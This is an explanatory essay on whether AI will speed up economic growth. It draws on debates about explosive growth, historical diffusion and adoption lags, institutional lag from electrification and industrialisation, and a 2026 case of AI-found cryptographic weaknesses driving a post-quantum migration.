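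Computers did not restart the acceleration of economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* checked Kurzweil's forecast that they would, and found that American growth had stayed on trend except in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

### Researchers that can be copied

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, Besiroglu argues that electricity and computers failed to accelerate growth because they could not fully replace people. An AI that can do research could accelerate it, because its owners can turn money into more researchers by buying chips and running more copies. A human population can grow by a few per cent a year at most, whereas the computation used to train AI systems had been doubling every six months.

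Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe a similar result from the economist Pascual Restrepo. Restrepo finds that if AI can do essentially all the work people do, growth no longer depends on human labour and instead follows the growth of computing resources.

Clancy agrees that such a loop is possible in principle. He sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that growth will reach ten times the past century's rate and stay there for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65 per cent once AI can do the vast majority of human tasks. They disagree mainly about what happens before AI can do everything.

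### Why cheap light did not speed up the economy

The main economic objection is that when one thing becomes very cheap, spending shifts to whatever stays scarce. An industry's contribution to growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by how fast it improves. The cost of light in hours of work halved about every 12 years, an improvement of about 6 per cent a year. But people spent about 0.7 per cent of world output on light in 2005, and at that share this progress would add just 0.04 percentage points to annual growth.

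In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half make lamps and half cut hair, and customers always want one haircut with each lamp. If lamp-making becomes ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make the lamps while 91 cut hair, and output rises by 82 per cent. Even if lamps needed no labour, output could at most double. After that, the economy would grow only as fast as barbers became more productive. Quiggin (2012), in *Singularity review repost*, credits the economist William Baumol with making this point in the 1960s, and notes that a haircut takes as long as it did a century ago.

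Lamps and haircuts are an extreme case because customers can't substitute one for the other. Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, made a more general argument about computing. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, or how much more people buy when the price falls. If the elasticity is below 1, people spend less on computing as it gets cheaper, and its contribution to growth falls towards zero. If the elasticity is above 1, they spend more, and a growing part of the economy improves as fast as computer chips do. Growth stays near its usual rate only if the elasticity is very close to 1, which is why Quiggin calls it a knife-edge.

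Tsao and colleagues found that spending on light kept pace with income, which implies an elasticity of about 1, and the shrinking share in Britain suggests something lower. Quiggin guessed that the elasticity of demand for computing was slightly above 1. He saw what a much larger effect might look like in communications, where productivity growth rose from 4 or 5 per cent a year to about 70 per cent once messages became digital. He also thought the elasticity might stay near 1, because in fields such as weather forecasting each equal improvement takes exponentially more computation. He republished the analysis in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) to contribute to the current debate about AI and growth.

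Clancy applies the same reasoning to invention. Suppose every new technology requires many different tasks, none of which can be skipped. If machines take over half the tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the other half, and progress becomes twice as fast, however quick the machines are. If machines take over 1 per cent of the tasks each year while invention gets 1 per cent harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays constant. This would explain why a century of automation left American growth at about 2 per cent a year.

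Besiroglu replies that a few remaining human tasks would not hold growth back for long. He expects output to rise ten- to a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks always had to be done by humans. If tasks were as inseparable as the lamps and haircuts, output could rise at most fourfold, so his estimate assumes that plentiful AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. He also expects investors to concentrate on automating whatever is still scarce, because its price will be high. Clancy answers that investors have always had this incentive, and growth still did not speed up.

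Besiroglu's stronger reply is that AI could take over many tasks at once. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, and engineers had to redesign the work around them. A system that can do whatever a person does could fit into existing jobs with fewer changes. Clancy accepts that much faster or complete automation could cause explosive growth, so the speed of automation matters even if some tasks stay human. In the pessimistic case, where output can at most quadruple, it would grow by about 1.4 per cent a year if the change took a century and about 15 per cent a year if it took a decade.

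Some people in this debate have bet on whether AI will speed up the whole economy. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms they agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person grows by at least 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033, measured from its previous peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it needs a 20 per cent chance of winning to break even. If Moll and Ho win, AI may still have improved enormously, as lighting did while the economy grew at its usual pace.

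## Diffusion: how long technologies take to spread

Writers who expect AI to transform the world over decades mostly base that view on how slowly earlier technologies spread. If the third premise is right, and AI's feedback loop has to pass through the wider economy, slow adoption would also limit how fast AI can improve.

### Where to start and stop counting

People who disagree about how fast technologies spread are often comparing different stages. A technology is invented, first put to practical use, adopted by some people, and finally used heavily by most. Willis Carrier invented the first modern air-conditioning system in 1902, but cheap window units became available only in 1947. A quarter of Americans reported having air conditioning by 1963, and 87 per cent of single-family homes had it by 2009. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, uses this case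 to show how much the starting date matters. Air conditioning took 16 years to reach a quarter of Americans counting from the window unit, but 61 years counting from Carrier's system.

The measured length of a transition depends just as much on the end point chosen. Brazil began to promote flex-fuel cars, which run on any mix of petrol and ethanol, in 2003, and by 2009 they made up 90 per cent of new car sales. But Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, note that only 40 per cent of the cars registered in Brazil in 2010 were flex-fuel, and that ethanol supplied just 18 per cent of the energy for road transport. Sales can change within a few years, but old cars stay on the road, and drivers who can use ethanol may still buy petrol.

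Software avoids part of this delay. When a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, users get the new one at once, without waiting for an old machine to wear out. They may still take years to change how they work.

### The S-curve

The share of people using a technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, trace the use of such curves to the economist Zvi Griliches. In 1957 he fitted them to the share of corn land in the American Midwest that farmers planted with hybrid seed. The usual formula is the logistic curve

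Y = S / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where Y is the share of users at time t, S is the ceiling, b is the speed of the spread, and a sets the starting date.

One explanation for the shape is imitation. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 farmers use a new seed, and each at first persuades another farmer every two years. As the seed spreads, more of their neighbours already use it, so each farmer persuades fewer new ones.

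| Year | Farms using the seed | New users in the previous five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 5 | 110 | 100 |
| 10 | 600 | 490 |
| 15 | 948 | 348 |
| 20 | 996 | 48 |

Most farmers had the seed by year 10, though someone checking in year 5 might have concluded that they were not very interested.

This is a feedback loop, because existing users lead others to adopt, but it spreads the seed without improving it. A steep adoption curve is therefore not evidence of the self-improvement in the "slow-motion FOOM" analogy.

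Differences between users can produce the same adoption curve without any imitation. A large farm may gain enough from a new machine to buy it at a high price, while a small one waits until it is cheap. If most farms are medium-sized and the price falls steadily, most of them will buy at around the same time. We can't tell from the curve alone which explanation is right, so it doesn't show whether better information or a lower price would speed up adoption.

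Edwin Mansfield, another economist, studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required firms to buy new equipment. According to Grubler and colleagues, the cost of the investment and the profit firms expected from it explained most of the differences in speed of adoption, both in Mansfield's work and in a later study of 22 innovations. American brewers took two years to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption of the tin can, while British weaving mills took 52 years to do the same with an electric humidity gauge. In Mansfield's sample, an innovation that cost twice as much had to be 2.3 times as profitable to spread at the same speed.

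Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the logistic curve once researchers account for how intensively people use them. A household that already has electricity, for example, can keep buying appliances for decades.

### Adoption lags across countries

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its use in a given place. The best-known measurements come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

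Comin and Hobijn inferred how long each country took to adopt a technology, such as the telephone, from the shape of its growth curve there rather than from records of its first use. In their model, new versions of a technology keep arriving and each one adds less than the one before, so use grows steeply soon after adoption and then levels off. If growth is slowing faster in one of two otherwise similar countries, that country must have started more recently. Comin and Hobijn fitted the curve to American data, assumed that the technology behaved the same way elsewhere, and worked out each country's starting date.

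A 2008 version of the paper, with an average lag of 47 years and a median of 35, gives figures for each technology. The table shows some of them, with approximate American lags calculated from the paper's comparison of countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | American lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 101 | 57 |
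| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The broad pattern across dozens of countries is more trustworthy than any single estimate, which can be badly wrong. The method gives Britain a lag of about a century for passenger railways, although Britain had thousands of miles of track by the early 1850s. Comin and Hobijn also had to discard almost a third of their estimates, which put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented.

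Newer technologies spread sooner. For every decade later that a technology was invented, the lag before countries adopted it was 4.3 years shorter, and this rate was nearly the same before and after 1950. But the data end in 2003, which probably exaggerates the trend. Comin and Hobijn included a country only if they had more than ten years of figures for it, which excluded any country that first went online in 1998. This limited the longest lags for the internet to about 11 years, whereas steamships had two centuries to reach the slowest countries. The trend also can't continue in a straight line, because the lag would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002.

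Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. In their data, recent inventions did not always spread quickly. The average lag was 2 years for 4G mobile networks but 23 for wind power and 56 for solar power, whose invention they date to 1954. The 4G figure counts everyone within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. For electric cars, they measure a lag of 37 years from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although American manufacturers were already building electric cars in 1900.

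A technology can also arrive in a country long before most people there use it much. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which estimated an average lag of 42 years for 25 technologies, measures arrival and intensity of use separately. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use the technologies they have adopted only 53 per cent as intensively as rich countries do.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI because it largely reflects how long technologies took to reach poorer countries. In most of the world, anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot, so AI arrives almost immediately. The US lags, most of which are much shorter, are a better guide to what happens near the place of invention, but they are little help in estimating how long heavy use takes.

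### The dispute over energy transitions

Energy researchers had a similar argument in 2016. The geographer Vaclav Smil held the usual view. He described energy transitions as "prolonged affairs that take decades to accomplish" and thought larger ones take longer. Oil, for example, reached a quarter of the world's energy supply about nine decades after the first commercial American well in 1859.

Sovacool questioned this view in *How long will it take?* with ten cases in which a technology or fuel gained or lost a quarter of its market within 1 to 16 years. Together they affected almost a billion people, more than half of them in China, where a government programme raised the share of improved cooking stoves from under 1 per cent in 1982 to over 80 per cent in 1998. Indonesia took three years to move a quarter of its market to bottled-gas stoves, and the Netherlands took ten to do the same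 for natural gas after the discovery of a giant gas field.

Grubler and colleagues replied that Sovacool's fast cases were not comparable with the long transitions in the historical literature. Most of the countries had adopted technologies that others had already developed, so his figures left out the formative phase, the period of experiment that ends when about 2.5 per cent of potential users have adopted a technology. In a sample of 16 energy technologies, this phase lasted 22 years on average. The fast cases also tended to involve replacing one device or fuel while leaving most of the surrounding system in place.

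In the United States, replacing steam locomotives took 12 years, measured from 10 to 90 per cent of the change. Building the railway network took 54 years, and building the whole transport system, including roads, waterways and airways, took 80. The Soviet Union took 13 years to replace its steam locomotives and 80 to build its transport system, even though it had a centrally planned economy.

Grubler and colleagues also argued that Sovacool had halved his transition times by measuring only to 25 per cent of the market, when other researchers measured to 50. This overstates the difference, because on a logistic curve that ends at 100 per cent, going from 1 to 25 per cent takes about three-quarters as long as going from 1 to 50.

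Fouquet, who helped build the British lighting series, found in *Historical energy transitions* (2016) that even the fastest transition within a single sector took 30 years, and that transitions across the whole economy took much longer. The price of services such as light and heat mattered most, although a new technology could find buyers at a higher price if it offered something the old one lacked. Fouquet also found that declining industries could delay a transition by resisting it.

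The two sides disagreed more about what to count than about the facts. Sovacool concluded that both were partly right, because a large transition is often made up of smaller ones. The rise of oil included the moves from horses to cars, from steam to diesel in ships and trains, and from coal to oil in power stations and home heating. Any of these could happen quickly, even though the whole rise of oil took most of a century.

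### The case for a slow spread of AI

Crawford's Roots of Progress essay on engines and horses gives several reasons why AI may also spread slowly. Early versions of a technology need to become more powerful, efficient and reliable. They suit only a few uses at first, and engineers have to adapt them to others. People may also have to redesign whole systems around them, which is why electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. In October 2024 Crawford saw the same pattern in AI, which was good at helping programmers and generating images but had little memory, could hardly plan and was not reliable enough for critical work. Crawford also noted that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries.

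In the two years since, AI systems have become much better at planning and using other software, so part of the technical obstacle has shrunk. The argument now depends more on how long people take to redesign their work.

How slowly cars seem to have replaced horses also depends on the starting date. Once manufacturers could build practical cars, the share of cars among road vehicles rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 12 years, according to a study that Grubler and colleagues cite. Most of the earlier delay came from developing a suitable engine.

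In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish new AI methods, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with them and from the decision to adopt those products. They argue that each stage has its own limits on speed, and that a better model has little economic effect until companies have built products with it and people have adopted them. They therefore reject fast-takeoff scenarios and expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also consider highly consequential tasks separately. For example, a hospital has much more to check before it lets a model choose treatments than an office does before it lets one draft emails.

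Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" counts both electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Comin and Hobijn estimate that electricity took 57 years to reach the average country and the internet took 8, so calling AI "normal" leaves open whether there would be decades to adapt or only years. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and adoption is a good reason to expect economic effects to lag AI's abilities, but it does not show how capable AI will be when those effects arrive.

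### What fast transitions had in common

French nuclear power is the best example of a fast transition involving large, complicated equipment. After the oil crisis of the early 1970s, France announced a huge construction programme and built 56 reactors between 1974 and 1989. The nuclear share of its electricity rose from 4 per cent in 1970 to almost 40 per cent in 1982. The government could make decisions centrally, and a single national utility built reactors to standard designs. Households did not have to change anything, because the electricity came through the same wires. But France had created its atomic energy commission in 1945, so the fast phase followed almost thirty years of preparation.

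The Second World War shortened the preparation, or formative phase, of some technologies. Grubler and colleagues report unusually short formative phases for nuclear power, jet aircraft and fluid catalytic cracking, a way of turning heavy oil into petrol. All three emerged in wartime, when armed forces wanted results urgently and cared little about the price, and developers shared their inventions. These conditions brought the technologies into use quickly, but much of their civilian spread came after the war.

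Smartphones spread through millions of separate decisions. Most American adults had one within ten years of the iPhone's launch in 2007. Buyers could keep their phone numbers, use the existing mobile networks and internet, and see what a smartphone did by looking at a friend's. The first call from a portable mobile phone took place in 1973, so here too the fast phase came after a long period of development.

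In each case, the new technology could use a system that was already there, or someone would pay almost any price for it. Chatbots have most of the same advantages. They run on existing phones and computers, cost little or nothing to try, and are useful to one person even if nobody else at work has them. Reorganising a company so that AI agents do much of its work is more like building the railway network than replacing the locomotives.

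Selection affects the lists on both sides. Sovacool deliberately looked for fast cases. Smil and Grubler studied whole energy systems, which change slowly because many parts have to change together. Crawford chose engines and motors, which are famous, and took so long to spread, because they eventually reached almost everything. Comin and Hobijn's list is a better check, because they chose major technologies with good data rather than examples of fast or slow diffusion. Their average lags range from 5 years for MRI scanners to 118 for steamships.

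All these lists leave out most failures. Grubler and colleagues note that India ran many programmes to change household cooking fuels, but none produced shifts as rapid as those in China and Indonesia. Including technologies that never spread would make the historical record look even slower, but it would not help predict how fast an already popular technology will spread.

### How AI is spreading in 2026

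AI use is spreading quickly among firms. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Smith (2026) reports that two-thirds of the Texas firms surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in May 2026 used AI, up from 40 per cent two years earlier. If the share is following a logistic curve towards 100 per cent, it will take about eight years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, compared with 12 for the replacement of American steam locomotives. Two readings from one state are a weak basis for a forecast, but adoption between them was faster than in the early decades of steam or electricity.

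Individual use was also common by mid-2025, when 46 per cent of adults in an American survey used large language models at work (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025).

These surveys measure how many people and firms use AI, which is weak evidence of how much they rely on it. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one where AI agents process every order. Revenue is a better sign of heavy use because customers generally pay more as they use more. But it leaves out free use and can hide growth in use when prices fall, as spending on light did.

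Effects on jobs are a sign that AI has begun to change how firms work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used monthly records from the largest American payroll company, up to September 2025. They compared workers by how strongly AI could affect their occupations, controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to those in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had stayed stable. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces tasks rather than helping people do them. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19 per cent.

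Such changes may hardly affect unemployment at first. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI's effect may be showing up as slower hiring instead. This would fit the payroll evidence, since a firm that stops hiring affects young people first.

Call centres are a useful test of how fast AI spreads because the work consists of speech and text, customers already contact companies by phone or online, and an AI system needs little new equipment. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after rising in every earlier quarter since 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment kept pace with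 other office work until ChatGPT launched, then fell behind.

The timing suggests that AI is part of the cause, but doesn't prove it. By contrast, Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, describes overseas call-centre employment as still growing rapidly. Both accounts could be true if companies are moving work from rich countries to cheaper ones, but Revelio Labs also found that call centres in middle-income countries had stalled or shrunk.

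A fall of about 2 per cent a year is slow for an industry so open to automation, though the drop in the latest quarter was the steepest so far. Employment figures may also understate how far AI has spread, because a company can let AI answer simple questions and reduce its staff only as people leave, or customers may ask for help more often once they no longer have to wait.

### Does improvement have to wait for diffusion?

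This evidence shows that the full economic effects of a technology usually take decades to arrive, even when people start using it quickly. The third premise is the stronger claim that the technology can't improve very far until it has spread. Adoption lags are weak evidence for this. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, but shipbuilders kept improving them throughout that time.

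Inventors needed some users during the formative phase, when early customers discover faults and engineers learn which designs work. But this phase ends when only about 2.5 per cent of potential users have adopted the technology. Wartime governments also showed that a single determined buyer can pay for development before a large market exists. These technologies needed testing and money, and wide diffusion was only one way to provide them.

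AI passed the 2.5 per cent mark long ago, at least among the firms and workers in these surveys. Adoption figures can't show whether laboratories still need money, data or experience from firms that haven't yet adopted AI in order to improve the technology.

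## Institutional lag: how long factories, laws and regulators take to adapt

After people begin to use a technology, the firms, laws, regulators and professions around it still need time to adjust. This institutional lag is separate from the adoption lag, which ends when use begins. The sociologist William Ogburn first set out the idea in full in *Social Change* (1922), calling it "cultural lag". He argued that tools and machines usually change first, and that the customs and laws people had built around the old ones fit the new ones badly until they change too.

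Ogburn's main example was industrial accidents. American law had developed around small workshops with simple tools, and an injured worker generally had to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Factory machinery had made serious accidents common by about 1870, but most states passed laws to compensate injured workers regardless of fault only after 1910. In the roughly forty years between, workers and their families bore most of the cost of injuries.

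Adjusting to a technology can mean reorganising work to use it well, making rules for it, or repairing the harm it does to people. These take different lengths of time, and a delay in each has different effects.

### Forty years to rebuild the factory

The best-known study of slow reorganisation is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half in about 1920. When David was writing, computers were common in offices but economists could see no gain in the productivity figures. He thought electricity showed that such a delay was normal.

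Manufacturers had designed their factories around the steam engine. It turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand along the shaft in an order that suited the belt drive, and the whole shaft kept turning even if only one machine was in use. Owners built factories several storeys high, with heavy frames to hold the shafting, so that one engine could reach many machines.

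Some factory owners first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large motor. From the 1890s, many adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft that powered a few machines. Group drive wasted less power, and owners could install it in an old building without redesigning anything. Unit drive, with a separate motor for every machine, became common only after the First World War. It made the shafts and belts unnecessary, so engineers could place machines in the order materials moved through the plant, house them in light single-storey buildings, run cranes overhead, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

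Power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs, so the large gains came from the new layouts. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster in 1919–29 than in the decade before. David estimates that the spread of electric motors statistically accounts for about half of that acceleration, which came some forty years after Edison's power stations.

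Engineers and architects needed part of that time to learn how to design an electric factory. Owners whose old factories still worked also had little reason to build new ones, and many waited until they had to expand. Power from central stations was expensive until utilities built bigger stations.

Reorganisation also costs money before it raises output, which distorts productivity statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new procedures, training and software, and that national accounts leave out much of this investment. Suppose 100 workers make 100 pumps a week. The owner moves ten of them to planning a new way of working, so the other 90 make 90 pumps, and measured output per worker falls by 10 per cent. When the new system is ready, all 100 workers return to production and make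 130 pumps a week. Measured productivity has risen by 44 per cent from its low point, although the redesign improved it by only 30 per cent. Measured productivity is too low at first and then rises too fast, which gives the curve its J shape.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to estimate the missing investment. Investors valued companies with a lot of computer hardware and software at more than the equipment had cost, and the economists took the difference as a sign of unrecorded spending on reorganisation. Counting this spending raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9 per cent above the official figure. Share prices also reflect market power and optimism, so the estimate may be too high. The theory is hard to test early on, because a useful technology at the bottom of its J-curve and a useless one produce the same statistics.

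A forty-year lag is probably too long an estimate for AI. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) points out that computers raised productivity much sooner than steam had, and that AI's effects may also arrive sooner than those of earlier general-purpose technologies.

### New York's overhead wires

Electricity endangered people long before it raised productivity. In the 1880s, rival telegraph, telephone and lighting companies strung their own wires from poles above New York's streets, and some lighting wires carried enough voltage to kill. In 1884 the state legislature ordered the companies to put their wires underground by November 1885, but they mostly ignored the deadline. Construction of the underground conduits was slow, and several companies obtained court injunctions to stop the city from removing their wires.

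In October 1889 a New York lineman named John Feeks touched a telegraph wire that had become live through contact with a lighting wire, and died in front of a lunchtime crowd in the street below. In December a court lifted an injunction the lighting companies had won, and city crews began cutting down poles and wires. Most of the city's electric lights went out, and many New Yorkers began 1890 with candles and gas lamps. The legislature had acted fairly early, but its law protected hardly anyone for five years.

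Insurers moved faster. The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electrical installations in 1881, a year before Edison's power station opened in the city. Its members paid for fire damage, so they charged less to insure buildings that followed the rules. In Britain, a society of electrical engineers drew up fire-safety rules in 1882 that became the basis of the national wiring code. But fire insurers had much less reason to protect linemen or pedestrians from the wires.

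The people who knew most about electricity also had money at stake. After Feeks's death, Edison, whose company sold direct current, argued publicly that burying high-voltage wires would only move the deaths into manholes and houses, and said he would prefer to prohibit alternating current. The gas companies, which were losing customers, also played up the danger. Delay has some value while nobody knows which rule is right. If New York had quickly passed the law Edison wanted, it would have banned the system that later carried most of the world's electricity.

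In Britain, the lack of a national framework held electric power back. Local suppliers had built many small systems with different voltages and frequencies, so the country missed the savings of large power stations. In 1926, 44 years after the first public power stations, Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid. Within about nine years, British practice had caught up with the best in the United States.

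### Sixty years of nearly flat wages

Social harm took the longest to repair. Kishtainy, drawing on Allen's work, describes how real wages stagnated in the early Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose, and how wages kept up with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen estimates that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent a year. A person could have spent an entire working life in that period. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. The historian Gregory Clark's wage series starts to rise earlier, so the stagnation may have been shorter.

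Some workers did much worse than the average. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, which for a time increased demand for hand weavers. Then power looms replaced them. The number of hand-loom cotton weavers in Britain fell from roughly 240,000 in about 1820 to roughly 40,000 by 1850. Kishtainy describes weavers in Manchester who survived on collapsing wages by working 18 hours a day. Parliament rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808 and again in the 1830s.

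Not all of this was institutional lag. Allen gives a mostly economic explanation, in which the new machines needed more capital than the country was saving, so profits rose first and wages followed only once investment had caught up. War and expensive food also held down living standards. Kishtainy uses economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's distinction between displacement, in which machines take over people's tasks, and reinstatement, in which technology creates new tasks for people, such as operating telephones. Reinstatement grew stronger in the second half of the century, and much of it needed no new law.

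But institutions affected how much people suffered while they waited. Trade unions were illegal in Britain until 1824. Until 1846, Parliament kept tariffs on imported grain, which made bread more expensive. Most working men could not vote before the reforms of 1867 and 1884, so the people who needed help had little say in whether Parliament provided it. Kishtainy argues that governments now have policies for steering technology that nobody had in the early nineteenth century, though they still have to choose to use them.

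### Which delays hold a technology back

None of this history supports the fourth premise, that institutions adapt in step with change, but the delays had different consequences. Electric motors changed little in a factory until the manufacturer reorganised it, so slow reorganisation delayed the technology's effects. In New York, electric lighting was already in use, so the delay in enforcing the rules left people exposed to live wires. Weavers lost their trade as fast as power looms spread, regardless of what Parliament was doing.

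People who find history reassuring about AI rely mainly on cases like David's factories. They are right that slow reorganisation will probably delay much of AI's effect on output, but they often overlook that slow rule-making gives no such protection. The economist Diane Coyle makes both points in Project Syndicate's *Will the AI Revolution Lead to Greater Prosperity?* (2024). She sees little reason to expect AI to raise economic growth much in the short or medium term, but warns that social and political upheaval could be larger than the direct economic effect. Her example is the printing press, which helped Protestantism rise and so contributed to religious wars, although economists still struggle to trace its effect on growth.

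Slow rulemaking can delay a technology if the law forbids its use until a regulator approves it. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine while the regulator is undecided, whereas New York's lighting companies could put up wires until somebody stopped them. Software that diagnoses patients often needs a regulator's approval, but a general-purpose chatbot can usually go on sale without it. History therefore gives more reason to expect regulatory delays to slow the uses of AI that need approval than those that don't.

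### A test from December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-assisted attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

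A replacement, post-quantum cryptography, already exists. Its methods should withstand attacks by quantum computers because they use different mathematics without the same weaknesses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards for these methods in 2024. That took ten years, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies. Organisations now have to install the new methods, and their target dates are years apart.

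| Target date | Who | What they plan to finish |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | All their own systems |
| End of 2027 | NIST | A pilot project on some of its systems |
| 2029 | Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Full migration |
| End of 2030 | US federal agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems |
| End of 2031 | US federal agencies | Digital signatures in the most important systems |
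| 2035 | US federal agencies | Remaining systems |

Key establishment lets two computers agree on a secret key, and a digital signature proves who sent a message. The 2030 and 2031 deadlines come from a June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), and the 2035 date comes from Vought's memorandum. The three technology companies had set their 2029 target before the December findings, according to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026).

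Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish "several years out", but their new schedule has them finishing about three and a half years before federal agencies must complete even key establishment in their most important systems, and more than eight years before the last federal systems change. In mid-2027, under Vought's plan, agencies will still be listing where they use the old methods and starting their first pilots. NIST warned in its October guidance that even the official dates "leave little margin".

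The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. Anthropic and OpenAI are young companies that control their own systems, while federal agencies have many old ones, some of which cannot run the new methods. Officials also chose the dates with quantum computers in mind, months before the AI findings became public. Vought's memorandum excludes national security systems, which have stricter rules. New purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

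The government gave advice quickly. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the operators of national security systems to move faster, and eight large technology companies backed the government's call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Cloudflare's chief executive told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. Britain's cybersecurity chief asked organisations with sensitive data to speed up, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. That caution is reasonable, because a rushed replacement can break working systems.

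Delays in replacing old cryptography do not slow the AI systems that find its weaknesses, but they give other people more time to find and exploit them. Some of the harm would be permanent, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once a way to break the encryption exists. Switching to new encryption in 2030 would not protect messages copied in 2026.

This complicates the distinction between reorganising work and making rules. Slow reorganisation holds back a technology when people are reorganising to use it, as when they rebuild a factory. Replacing cryptography is also a reorganisation, but people do it to defend themselves against a technology, so doing it slowly leaves them exposed for longer, just as a missing rule does.

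The case also counts in favour of slow institutions, because NIST started so early that it had a replacement ready two years before the announcement. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the move to new methods was already under way. Some of this was luck, because officials had been preparing for quantum computers rather than AI, and the weaknesses happened not to affect the new standards. Those standards may not stay safe. Otto reports that in the same week Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, though not enough for a practical attack.

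### What AI could hurry and what it could not

All these delays occurred when people did the redesigning, drafting and checking. AI could now do much of that work. In his memorandum, Vought already tells agencies to automate the search for old cryptography because manual searches are often inadequate. An AI system that can find a flaw in an encryption method can probably also find the programs that use the method, rewrite them and test the result.

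In David's factories, such help would have shortened the learning, and engineers might have had good designs for unit drive in the 1890s instead of the 1920s. Owners would still have had to pay for new buildings, and many would still have waited for the old ones to wear out. Offices face less of this delay, since much of what they must change is software and written procedure. AI is therefore likely to shorten reorganisation most where work consists of handling information. This would weaken the reassuring argument, because slow reorganisation is what holds a technology back.

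Checking work is harder to delegate to AI than drafting it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes this problem in cryptography. If an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code to see whether it works. For subtler results, a computer can check a formal proof, but a human expert often has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. Similarly, AI might find every clause in a draft law that conflicts with an existing statute, but the people who wanted the law still have to decide whether it does what they intended.

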